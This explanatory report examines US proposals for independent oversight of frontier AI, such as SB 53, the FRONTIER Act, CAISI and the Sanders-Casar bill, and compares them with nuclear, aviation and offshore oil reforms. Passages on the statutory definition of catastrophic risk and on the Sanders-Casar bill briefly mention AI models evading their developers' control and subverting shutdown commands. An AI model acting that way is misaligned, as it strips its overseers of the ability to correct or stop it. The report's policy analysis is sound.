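# How proposals for independent frontier AI oversight use the lessons of past disasters

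## Frontier AI oversight and the disaster reforms it is compared with

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Under independent oversight, a body that these companies do not control would check their safety, with access to the evidence and some power to act on it. American law provides little of this so far. Lawmakers, researchers and some of the companies have proposed changing that. To argue for a particular design, they often cite nuclear power, medicines, aviation, offshore oil or finance, where a disaster led to a new regulator or a new kind of inspection.

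David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California San Diego, argues in the Los Angeles Times essay *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that the largest AI companies should build an equivalent of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which experts from each nuclear company inspect the others. Reactor owners created INPO after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, showed them that one company's bad performance could destroy public confidence in all of them. Victor would start with the few big AI firms that work in the United States. He discloses that he sits on INPO's advisory board.

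Others draw different advice from nuclear power. A 2025 article in the policy journal Just Security warned of "AI's Chernobyl moment", mainly because of the backlash it could cause. The article cited statistical work that associated Three Mile Island with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide and found that countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build plants after Chernobyl than before. American utilities had all but stopped ordering reactors before 1979, so the accidents probably do not explain the whole decline. The article made modest recommendations: government experts who can test models, a central system for reporting incidents, and no heavy rules. By October 2026 a former safety lead at OpenAI wanted much more, asking for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" around releases, as Chen (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI employee says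 AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes federal examiners who work inside AI companies, as examiners do at major banks and nuclear plants.

Different people cite the history of nuclear power to support company peer review, light government testing, regulation like that of nuclear plants, and resident federal examiners. The American nuclear industry has both peer review and a federal regulator with inspectors on site, which people who recommend only one of the two tend not to mention.

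### How developers judge their own models

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the copy of the code published by the legal database Counsel Stack. A developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year counts as large and has heavier duties.

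The chief duty is to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The company decides what level of capability would make a model dangerous, tests its models against that level, applies safeguards where a model reaches it, and decides whether to release. Counsel Stack's copy of the relevant section refers to "thresholds used by the large frontier developer". Outsiders can read these thresholds, but the company doesn't need an outsider to agree that they are right. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* contrasts this with nuclear facilities, which the government sorts into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards.

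In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups claimed that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do or whether companies keep their own commitments. That is a little too strong, since California already requires companies to publish the frameworks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis. But what outsiders learn still depends heavily on what the companies agree to show.

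Outside oversight would add access to the evidence, an independent judgement of it, and power to act. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, combines all three. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would require each of the very largest developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it found a catastrophe imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would lapse after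 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

An auditor with access to a company but no power over it can only report what it finds. An agency with power also needs access, because otherwise it has to rely on what the company tells it.

The bill has not become law. It went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte, so that it would override only weaker state laws.

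### Four kinds of proposal

The proposals fall into four kinds.

- A new agency with licensing or approval powers would review the evidence about a model and could refuse permission to train or release it.
- Third-party evaluation required by law would oblige developers to hire outside auditors or testers, whom the government might license.
- Government safety institutes test frontier models themselves, usually by agreement with the developer and without power to block a release.
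- State frontier AI laws place duties on developers, such as safety plans and incident reports, where Congress has not legislated.

The case for licensing rests on an argument about compensation. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that insurance, bonds and liability work only if a company can pay for harm afterwards. Nobody could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that the developers themselves describe, so, on this view, only controls that apply before any harm occurs are adequate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved some way towards that position on 30 November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his outline for legislation includes independent testing, with government authority to block unsafe models.

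The main examples of institutes are CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. A June 2026 House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have written CAISI into law with $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). According to Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI* (2026), California's state law is in force, a similar New York law takes effect in 2027, and Illinois will require third-party audits from 2028.

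These kinds of proposal overlap. State laws are grouped by who passes them, and the Illinois law includes the audits of the second kind. The FRONTIER Act combines private verifiers with a government power of suspension. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported in November that a group of experts that Governor Gavin Newsom convened had recommended state-set standards, independent testing through all stages of development and authority to order emergency shutdowns. If the legislature agreed, California's law, which is now mostly about disclosure, would provide powers much closer to those of an agency.

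### The statutory meaning of catastrophic risk

Nearly all of these bills depend on the term "catastrophic risk", and they define it in nearly the same words. In SB 53 it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or releases it, will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in destroying or damaging more than $1 billion worth of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

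- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, harm from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

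The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps both numbers, adds cyber weapons to the list, and replaces "expert-level" help with help that is not publicly available. The Great American AI Act draft used the same two numbers. A frontier AI bill in the New York State Senate and *HB4705* in the Illinois General Assembly begin their definitions with the same phrase, "a foreseeable and material risk". HB4705 is a different bill from SB 315, the Illinois law with the audits.

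The thresholds serve different purposes in different bills. In SB 53 they determine which risks a company must plan for. In the FRONTIER Act they also determine when the government may step in, since an emergency order requires a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. Anthropic's draft federal bill limits intervention further. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, the government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk above the same thresholds, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The firm adds that no incident the leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused harm on that scale. The power might still apply, because the thresholds define risk and a regulator would not have to wait for deaths to occur. But the regulator would have to show that the deaths were foreseeable, which is hard to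 do for something that has never happened.

### The disasters and their reforms

The table lists the disasters that come up most in these debates or that led to the reforms advocates borrow. The last column gives the reform that people usually credit to each disaster.

| Date | Disaster | Industry | Deaths or losses | Reform usually credited to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 | Elixir Sulfanilamide, a poisonous liquid medicine | Medicines (US) | More than 100 deaths | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (1938), with evidence of safety before sale |
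| 1956 | Grand Canyon mid-air collision | Aviation (US) | 128 deaths | Federal Aviation Act (1958) and a single federal aviation agency |
| 1957–62 | Thalidomide | Medicines (worldwide) | Around 10,000 children born with malformations | Kefauver-Harris Amendments (1962), with proof of effectiveness and formal approval |
| 1974 | Crash of TWA Flight 514 | Aviation (US) | 92 deaths | Aviation Safety Reporting System (1976) for near misses |
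| 1979 | Three Mile Island | Nuclear power (US) | No deaths directly attributed; cleanup of about $1 billion | INPO (1979) and industry peer review |
| 1986 | Chernobyl | Nuclear power (Soviet Union) | About 30 deaths within months; estimates of later cancer deaths in the thousands | World Association of Nuclear Operators (1989) |
| 1988 | Piper Alpha platform fire | Offshore oil (UK) | 167 deaths | Mandatory safety cases and a new offshore safety regulator |
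| 2001 | Collapse of Enron | Finance and auditing (US) | Tens of billions of dollars in investor losses | Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) and a public overseer of auditors |
| 2010 | Deepwater Horizon blowout | Offshore oil (US) | 11 deaths and a vast oil spill | Break-up of the Minerals Management Service |
| 2011 | Fukushima Daiichi | Nuclear power (Japan) | No deaths from acute radiation; more than 2,000 linked to the evacuation | Nuclear Regulation Authority (2012) |
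| 2018–19 | Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes | Aviation (Indonesia, Ethiopia) | 346 deaths | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act (2020) |

The size of the reform does not match the number of deaths. Three Mile Island killed nobody directly and is the case that AI writers cite most approvingly, while a crash that killed 92 people led to a reporting scheme. Crediting a disaster with a reform also requires some caution. Versions of the 1938 drug law had been before Congress since 1933, so the poisoned medicine may have done more to win votes for the law than to inspire it.

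The AI definition of catastrophe was not written to classify the past disasters in these rows, but it suits the crashes and explosions among them. The 737 MAX crashes and Piper Alpha easily meet its threshold of 50 people. Deepwater Horizon meets only the property threshold, and Three Mile Island is borderline even there. The definition fits badly with the slow or scattered harms behind drug approval and auditing reform, two models that AI proposals borrow from freely. Thalidomide harmed people one prescription at a time, which is hard to call a single incident, and most of Enron's losses would not count because the FRONTIER Act excludes loss in the value of equity.

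### Testing a borrowed lesson

Five questions bring out how much a precedent really supports:

1. What failed? A reform aimed at careless operators is poor evidence about a regulator that was too close to its industry.
2. What did the reformers change?
3. What power did the new body receive? It may be able to inspect, to publish, to fine, to withhold a licence, or only to advise.
4. Which AI proposal cites the reform?
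5. What does the citation leave out?

Victor's essay shows how these comparisons work. It attributes the nuclear failure to one company's performance, after which companies began to inspect each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In an interview, KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, he called the arrangement informal and non-binding, at least initially, so INPO had little formal power. The corresponding AI proposal is a consortium of the largest developers. The comparison leaves out the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that has licensed American commercial reactors since 1975. INPO developed alongside a regulator that could close a plant. Victor comes close to conceding that AI lacks a comparable threat, since he thinks that other industries regulate themselves partly from fear of government, and that government seems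 to have lost the ability to intervene credibly in AI.

Each appeal to such a precedent is an argument by analogy. The argument is that an industry became safer after a disaster was followed by reform, and that a similar reform should help with AI because it has the same kind of safety problem. This holds only if the reform caused the improvement and whatever made it work is also present in AI. The analogy is weak when it relies on shared features that did not contribute to the reform's success, such as public fear or great promise, or when it counts only the disasters after which safety improved.

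The published objections mostly concern conditions that held in the earlier cases but are missing for AI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) sees some use in comparing AI with nuclear weapons, since both put enormous decisions in the hands of single individuals, but the harm from a released model comes later, when other people misuse it at scale. The comparison with nuclear power has a related problem, because an inspector can visit a reactor on its site, while a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public may be running anywhere. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, favours learning from the nuclear industry but grants that algorithms are harder to count and weights easier to hide. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* adds that nuclear technology was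 more straightforward to control because states developed it, whereas private companies develop AI, and that accidents still happened.

These objections are stronger against some proposals than others. The difficulty of counting algorithms is a serious problem for a treaty that depends on inventories, but much less so for an examiner who already works inside the company. Victor told KPBS that "there are no perfect mirrors". That is true, but it is a weak defence, because the important question is whether the AI industry has a counterpart to the part of the old industry that made the reform work.

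## Separating the regulator from the promoter

Governments that want a new industry to succeed often ask one body both to promote it and to keep it safe. This is convenient at first, because the few people who understand the technology well enough to regulate it already work for that body. The conflict of interest develops later, and it can do harm even if nobody is corrupt.

1. The head of the body answers for both jobs. Growth shows up every year in reactors, flights or royalties, while nobody can count the accidents that did not happen, so the head's superiors mostly look at growth.
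2. Both jobs draw on one budget, and the legislators who vote for it usually want the industry.
3. A safety finding then arrives with a price, such as a shutdown, a refit or a delayed licence. The price falls at once on the body's other job.
4. The head asks for another study, accepts the company's estimate or makes the fix voluntary. Staff notice which findings are welcome and look less hard for the others.

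To separate safety regulation from industry promotion, a government can reword the responsible body's mission, appoint separate leaders, divide the budget, stop staff from moving between the two, or hand the safety work to another ministry. Five reforms in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil differed considerably in how many of these measures they attempted.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

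The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private American companies own reactors, and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging these reactors and protecting the public from them. In 1961 the AEC put its licensing staff under a separate director, but he reported to the same five commissioners as the rest of the agency.

The conflict became public in hearings that opened in January 1972 on emergency core cooling systems, which flood a reactor with water when it loses its normal coolant. Some of the AEC's own scientists doubted that the systems would work as designed, and critics accused the commission of playing those doubts down.

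The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 abolished the AEC. Licensing and inspection went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with its own commissioners and budget. Reactor development and weapons production went to a research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. That agency was also responsible for safety at its own weapons plants, so the old conflict remained there. The Department of Energy still largely regulates itself at those sites.

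This split came more than four years before Three Mile Island and was not a response to a disaster. After the 1973 oil crisis, the Nixon and Ford administrations wanted a single agency for energy research, and the cooling dispute would have made it hard to leave reactor licensing inside that agency. The AEC is therefore a precedent for separating regulation from promotion before a catastrophe, but a poor one for the claim that separation is enough. The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, and the presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced how they worked.

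### The Federal Aviation Administration

On 11 May 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had sent badly packed oxygen generators as cargo, and they started a fire in a hold that had no smoke detector or extinguisher. After a fire on another aircraft in 1988, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, had asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require both. The FAA had declined, saying the cost outweighed the benefit. Three months before the crash, FAA staff had written a memo recommending that the agency re-examine ValuJet's fitness to fly.

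Until October 1996, the law required the FAA to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. Congress then removed the word "promoting" and made safety and security the highest priorities, but the reform went little further. The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they wanted to address a public perception of conflict between the two roles, and did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions.

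The FAA kept the same administrator, staff, budget and parent department. It is still required by statute to encourage the development of civil aeronautics, and it still runs air traffic control, whose safety it also oversees. Of the five reforms, this one separated regulation from promotion the least, and the deletion of a word is weak evidence that the United States took promotion away from its aviation regulator.

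### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that a day crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas into the shared pipelines, which fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people, most of them while they sheltered in the accommodation block.

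The platform's inspectors worked for the Department of Energy, which also issued drilling licences and had an interest in producing oil. One of them had visited in June. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the department's inspections had been too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. He recommended moving offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, which had no stake in oil output. The government did so in April 1991. A committee under J. H. Burgoyne had considered the same move in 1980, but its majority recommended leaving safety with the Department of Energy, over the dissent of its trade union members.

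Cullen also changed what the regulator would ask for. Offshore rules had consisted largely of detailed requirements, which an inspector could check one by one without asking whether the platform as a whole was safe. Under regulations made in 1992, the operator must instead write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the installation is safe enough. In it the operator has to

- identify the hazards that could cause a major accident;
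- show that its controls reduce the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth;
- show that people could reach a refuge and then escape;
- show that its management system keeps all of this working from day to day.

HSE can reject the case, and an installation may not operate without an accepted one.

People who work on AI find the safety case attractive because it suits a technology for which nobody can yet write good detailed rules. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has researched what a safety case for a frontier model would contain. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, asks Congress in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) to forbid AI systems whose developers cannot make a robust safety case about their dangerous capabilities. California's safety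 frameworks resemble safety cases in that the company writes the argument, but officials lack the power to reject them, which the North Sea rules depend on.

Britain has not had another offshore accident on the scale of Piper Alpha. It is impossible to tell how much separation contributed to this, because safety regulation moved to HSE at almost the same time as the safety case was introduced. The energy ministry kept environmental regulation of the same platforms.

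### The Minerals Management Service

Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service in 1982. It leased offshore drilling areas, collected the royalties and enforced the safety rules. The royalties brought in billions of dollars a year, making the agency one of the largest sources of federal income after taxes. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that employees in the royalty programme had accepted gifts from oil companies and partied with the companies' staff.

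The Deepwater Horizon rig blew out on 20 April 2010. A month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service, which was completed in October 2011. One bureau now leases the sea floor, another enforces safety, and a separate office collects the revenue, so safety inspectors no longer report to managers with revenue targets.

All three still answer to the Secretary of the Interior, who is also responsible for energy production on federal land and water. The national commission on the spill wanted the head of the safety authority to serve a fixed term, to protect against political pressure, but Congress did not provide for one. Salazar also made the split by departmental order, which a later secretary could reverse more easily than a statute.

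### Japan's nuclear regulator

Until 2012, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's reactors. It was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Japan had joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which has been in force since 1996 and requires member states to separate the regulator effectively from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Yet in 2007 an International Atomic Energy Agency review team judged NISA effectively independent and suggested only that the law make this clearer.

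The same year, NISA asked an electric utility to arrange for local people to put favourable questions at a public meeting about reactor fuel. The request became public in July 2011, four months after the Fukushima Daiichi disaster. In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that regulators had known for years that a tsunami could cut all power at the plant, and it blamed collusion between government, regulators and the operator.

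The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA in September 2012. It is part of the Environment Ministry's portfolio, but the prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent. A rule restricts its officials from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power, though most of its first staff came from NISA and the rule allowed exceptions for the first five years. In November 2024 the authority refused a reactor restart for the first time, because there might be an active fault beneath the reactor at Tsuruga. NISA's parent ministry, which promoted nuclear power, had reason to avoid such a decision.

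The 2007 review is the most troubling detail in the five cases for anyone designing an AI overseer, because experienced outsiders examined a regulator inside a ministry that promoted the industry it regulated and saw little wrong.

### CAISI and UK AISI

The two government bodies that test frontier models both sit inside departments that are meant to promote growth. The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, as ControlAI recounts, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory within the Commerce Department. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and announced that it would both evaluate commercial AI systems and enhance American innovation.

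On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. CAISI soon had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The first renaming dropped "safety", and the second put "innovation" ahead of "standards". These changes are weak evidence, but they are consistent with CAISI's superiors wanting it to help the industry.

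CAISI has never had a statute of its own, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026), and the head of NIST has filled in since.

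In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that a White House office had since asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry.

The silence fits the fourth step of the conflict of interest, in which unwelcome findings disappear without anyone forbidding them. But a body with so little money and no permanent head may simply be struggling to produce reports, or officials may be classifying more of the work. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the June 2026 executive order on frontier models, which directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified benchmarking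 process. The order asked companies to submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners.

That June, the government also showed that it could take a model off the market without using CAISI. The Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Commerce also decides which AI chips American companies may sell abroad. In late 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, though none had shipped. Whatever the merits of those approvals, the department's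 leaders hear constantly from companies they might have to restrain.

UK AISI began as a government taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which in January 2025 published a plan to expand AI investment and adoption across Britain. Like CAISI, it has no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release.

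The British safety institute has much the same formal conflict of interest, but it has more money and has continued to publish evaluations of frontier models. Housing a safety institute with the promoter therefore does not by itself stop it from publishing. The British arrangement has had an easier test, however, because the institute can only report and has never had to stop a product launch or deter an investment that its minister wanted.

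### Where the bills would put the overseer

Most federal proposals leave oversight in the Commerce Department. In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved Jay Obernolte's bill to put the department's CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Great American AI Act draft would do the same, and FedScoop reports that under it CAISI would write voluntary guidelines, evaluate AI systems and monitor progress. The FRONTIER Act would add an under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

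Leaving oversight in the Commerce Department matters more in the FRONTIER Act than in the draft, because the Act would give the Commerce Secretary a suspension power. A conflict of interest does limited damage when the conflicted body can only publish guidelines, but each suspension would hurt an American company that the secretary has a duty to promote. Independent auditors would make the evidence harder to ignore, though the secretary would still make the decision.

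Maria Cantwell of Washington State, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that also relies on the Commerce Department. NIST would write the safety standards, and government and independent experts would test models continuously, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. She chaired the committee until 2025 and could do so again now that Democrats have won the Senate. Committees tend to keep work in the agencies they supervise. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their jurisdictions. This desire to protect jurisdiction probably explains why so many bills give the work to Commerce better than any theory about conflicts of interest does.

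Two other designs use agencies outside Commerce. In one, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Department of Energy run a mandatory evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not deploy without taking part. The department's laboratories already do classified testing. But the department also funds AI research, and it is the successor to the part of the Atomic Energy Commission that kept the promotional work when the commission was split in 1974. The senators would therefore be giving oversight of AI to the side that lost its regulatory role in that split.

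Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would divide oversight between NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA). His Secure A.I. Development Act of July 2026 would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board based at NIST, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Developers would have to give the NSA their model weights at least 21 days before putting a model on the market, or pay at least $100,000 for each day it stayed available. The NSA doesn't promote the AI industry, but it works in secret, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had been lenient with a developer.

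In October Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). A Republican objection blocked one of his AI safety bills around the start of that month (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

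The proposal that separates AI oversight most clearly from the Commerce Department is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas presented on 23 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a cabinet-level agency for AI with an expert advisory board. The agency would monitor frontier models at every stage for dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and supervise the removal of any it found. The bill would also ban superintelligence, defined to include both systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

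Development of advanced AI would pause until the department had written its rules. Companies would then submit plans before development and need final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). They would need a federal charter and have to open their systems, staff and facilities to the regulator, as Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported. A company that broke the ban could lose its charter, and a person who did so could go to prison for up to 20 years.

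The sponsors' summary does not give the new department a duty to help the industry grow. Leaving out that duty would settle the conflict within the department but not higher up, because the president can normally fire a cabinet secretary, and the current president told the United Nations in September that he would not "stifle growth". The NRC and Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority have commissioners with fixed terms partly to deal with this problem.

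ControlAI's design comes closer to theirs. It would move the US institute out of the Commerce Department and put it under commissioners with staggered terms, split almost evenly between the parties, with power to license the training of large models. Fees from the companies would fund it. This would free the regulator from a hostile budget committee but also make it depend on the industry's continued activity, which is a smaller version of the old problem.

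The Sanders–Casar bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants stronger action, called for "a more measured approach".

### Who cites the lesson

Few advocates use the history that would help them most. Sanders mentions Chernobyl to convey how large an AI catastrophe could be. His and Casar's summary of the bill compares its prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Neither comparison concerns who should regulate. Casar came nearest to addressing that question when he told reporters that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry". He was arguing against self-regulation,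 and a regulator inside the Commerce Department would meet that objection.

ControlAI explicitly asks for separation, but models its regulator on the Securities and Exchange Commission and its funding on the fees the drug regulator charges. It cites no disaster and does not mention the AEC. Critics of CAISI's new link to the White House also want a body insulated from politics. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan technical experts. She did not cite nuclear or offshore history either.

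The writers who invoke the AEC by name draw the opposite conclusion. Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, recommend the 1954 framework in *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025). They admire its single federal regulator and clear national rules, which encouraged companies to commercialise nuclear technology while the United States competed with the Soviet Union, and credit it with keeping American development safe for generations.

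The case for one clear set of federal rules may be sound, but it doesn't require a regulator that also promotes the industry. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for about twenty years, and for the next half century the United States regulated commercial reactors through an agency with no promotional mission. If the long safety record supports either arrangement, it mostly supports the separate regulator.

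### The case for keeping safety and innovation together

The practical argument is that while companies submit models voluntarily, they may show less to an agency that could punish them for what it finds. NIST has spent decades writing standards with industry and has few powers it could use against companies. This is a good reason to be careful about giving CAISI enforcement work now, but it would be much weaker if a law compelled access, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would.

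ControlAI concedes in a footnote that taking the institute out of Commerce has many benefits and drawbacks, and accepts that lawmakers might keep it there or put it in Energy or Homeland Security. It rules out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies. Some people told the Associated Press that a link to the White House could help CAISI by bringing it more prominence and perhaps more money.

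A deeper argument is that somebody has to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, and that a regulator with only a safety mission will do this badly. It gets blamed for accidents but not for medicines that go undiscovered, so it has reason to refuse too much. Critics of the NRC have said this for decades, and in 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear technology. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act could reply that it already addresses this argument, since its verifiers would have to weigh a model's benefits too.

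A separate safety regulator might ignore the benefits of frontier AI, and that would make it a bad regulator. But the government can still weigh safety against benefits when different agencies are responsible for each. If the agencies disagree, the president or Congress has to choose between them, and there is usually some record of what the safety agency advised. When one agency holds both jobs, it can make the choice privately, and the public may learn of the safety advice only from an inquiry after an accident, as it did with the ValuJet memo.

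Separating an overseer from the promoter does not give it the knowledge or money it needs. According to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a longer copy of the Associated Press report, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, says that nobody yet has a standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. If Congress moved CAISI out of Commerce with its present $10 million, the new agency would have fewer reasons to hide its findings but hardly more ability to investigate.

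## Licences and pre-release approval on the nuclear, drug and aircraft models

An overseer with no duty to promote the industry still needs a way to act on a bad finding. The strongest power governments routinely give a safety regulator is the power to keep a product off the market until its maker supplies convincing evidence. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation and define it narrowly. The regulator requires a firm to test its product before a later step, such as a sale, and uses the data to decide whether the firm may take that step.

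Testing and the veto depend on each other. A regulator that can refuse a licence can also set the rules for testing, because it can turn down a company whose trials were badly run. It usually demands more evidence than the company would otherwise have gathered, and Carpenter and Ezell think most of the cost of approval comes from those experiments, not from the agency's decision. Several AI proposals described as an "FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration, include testing but no veto, or include neither.

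### How the three approvals work

A company that wants to build a power reactor in the United States sends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a safety analysis report. The report describes the design and the site, and includes calculations of what would happen in a set of accidents, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe. NRC engineers check the calculations and send back questions, sometimes for years, and a standing committee of experts reviews the result. The commission must hold a hearing before it allows construction, even if nobody objects.

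Companies used to need a construction permit for a nuclear plant and later an operating licence. Since 1989 they have been able to apply for one combined licence, but they may load fuel only after the NRC confirms that the plant matches the approved design. Southern Nuclear applied for combined licences for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2008, received them in 2012 and brought the first reactor into commercial service in 2023. NRC inspectors work at each plant for as long as it runs, and the NRC can order a plant to shut down. In March 1987 the commission shut down the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

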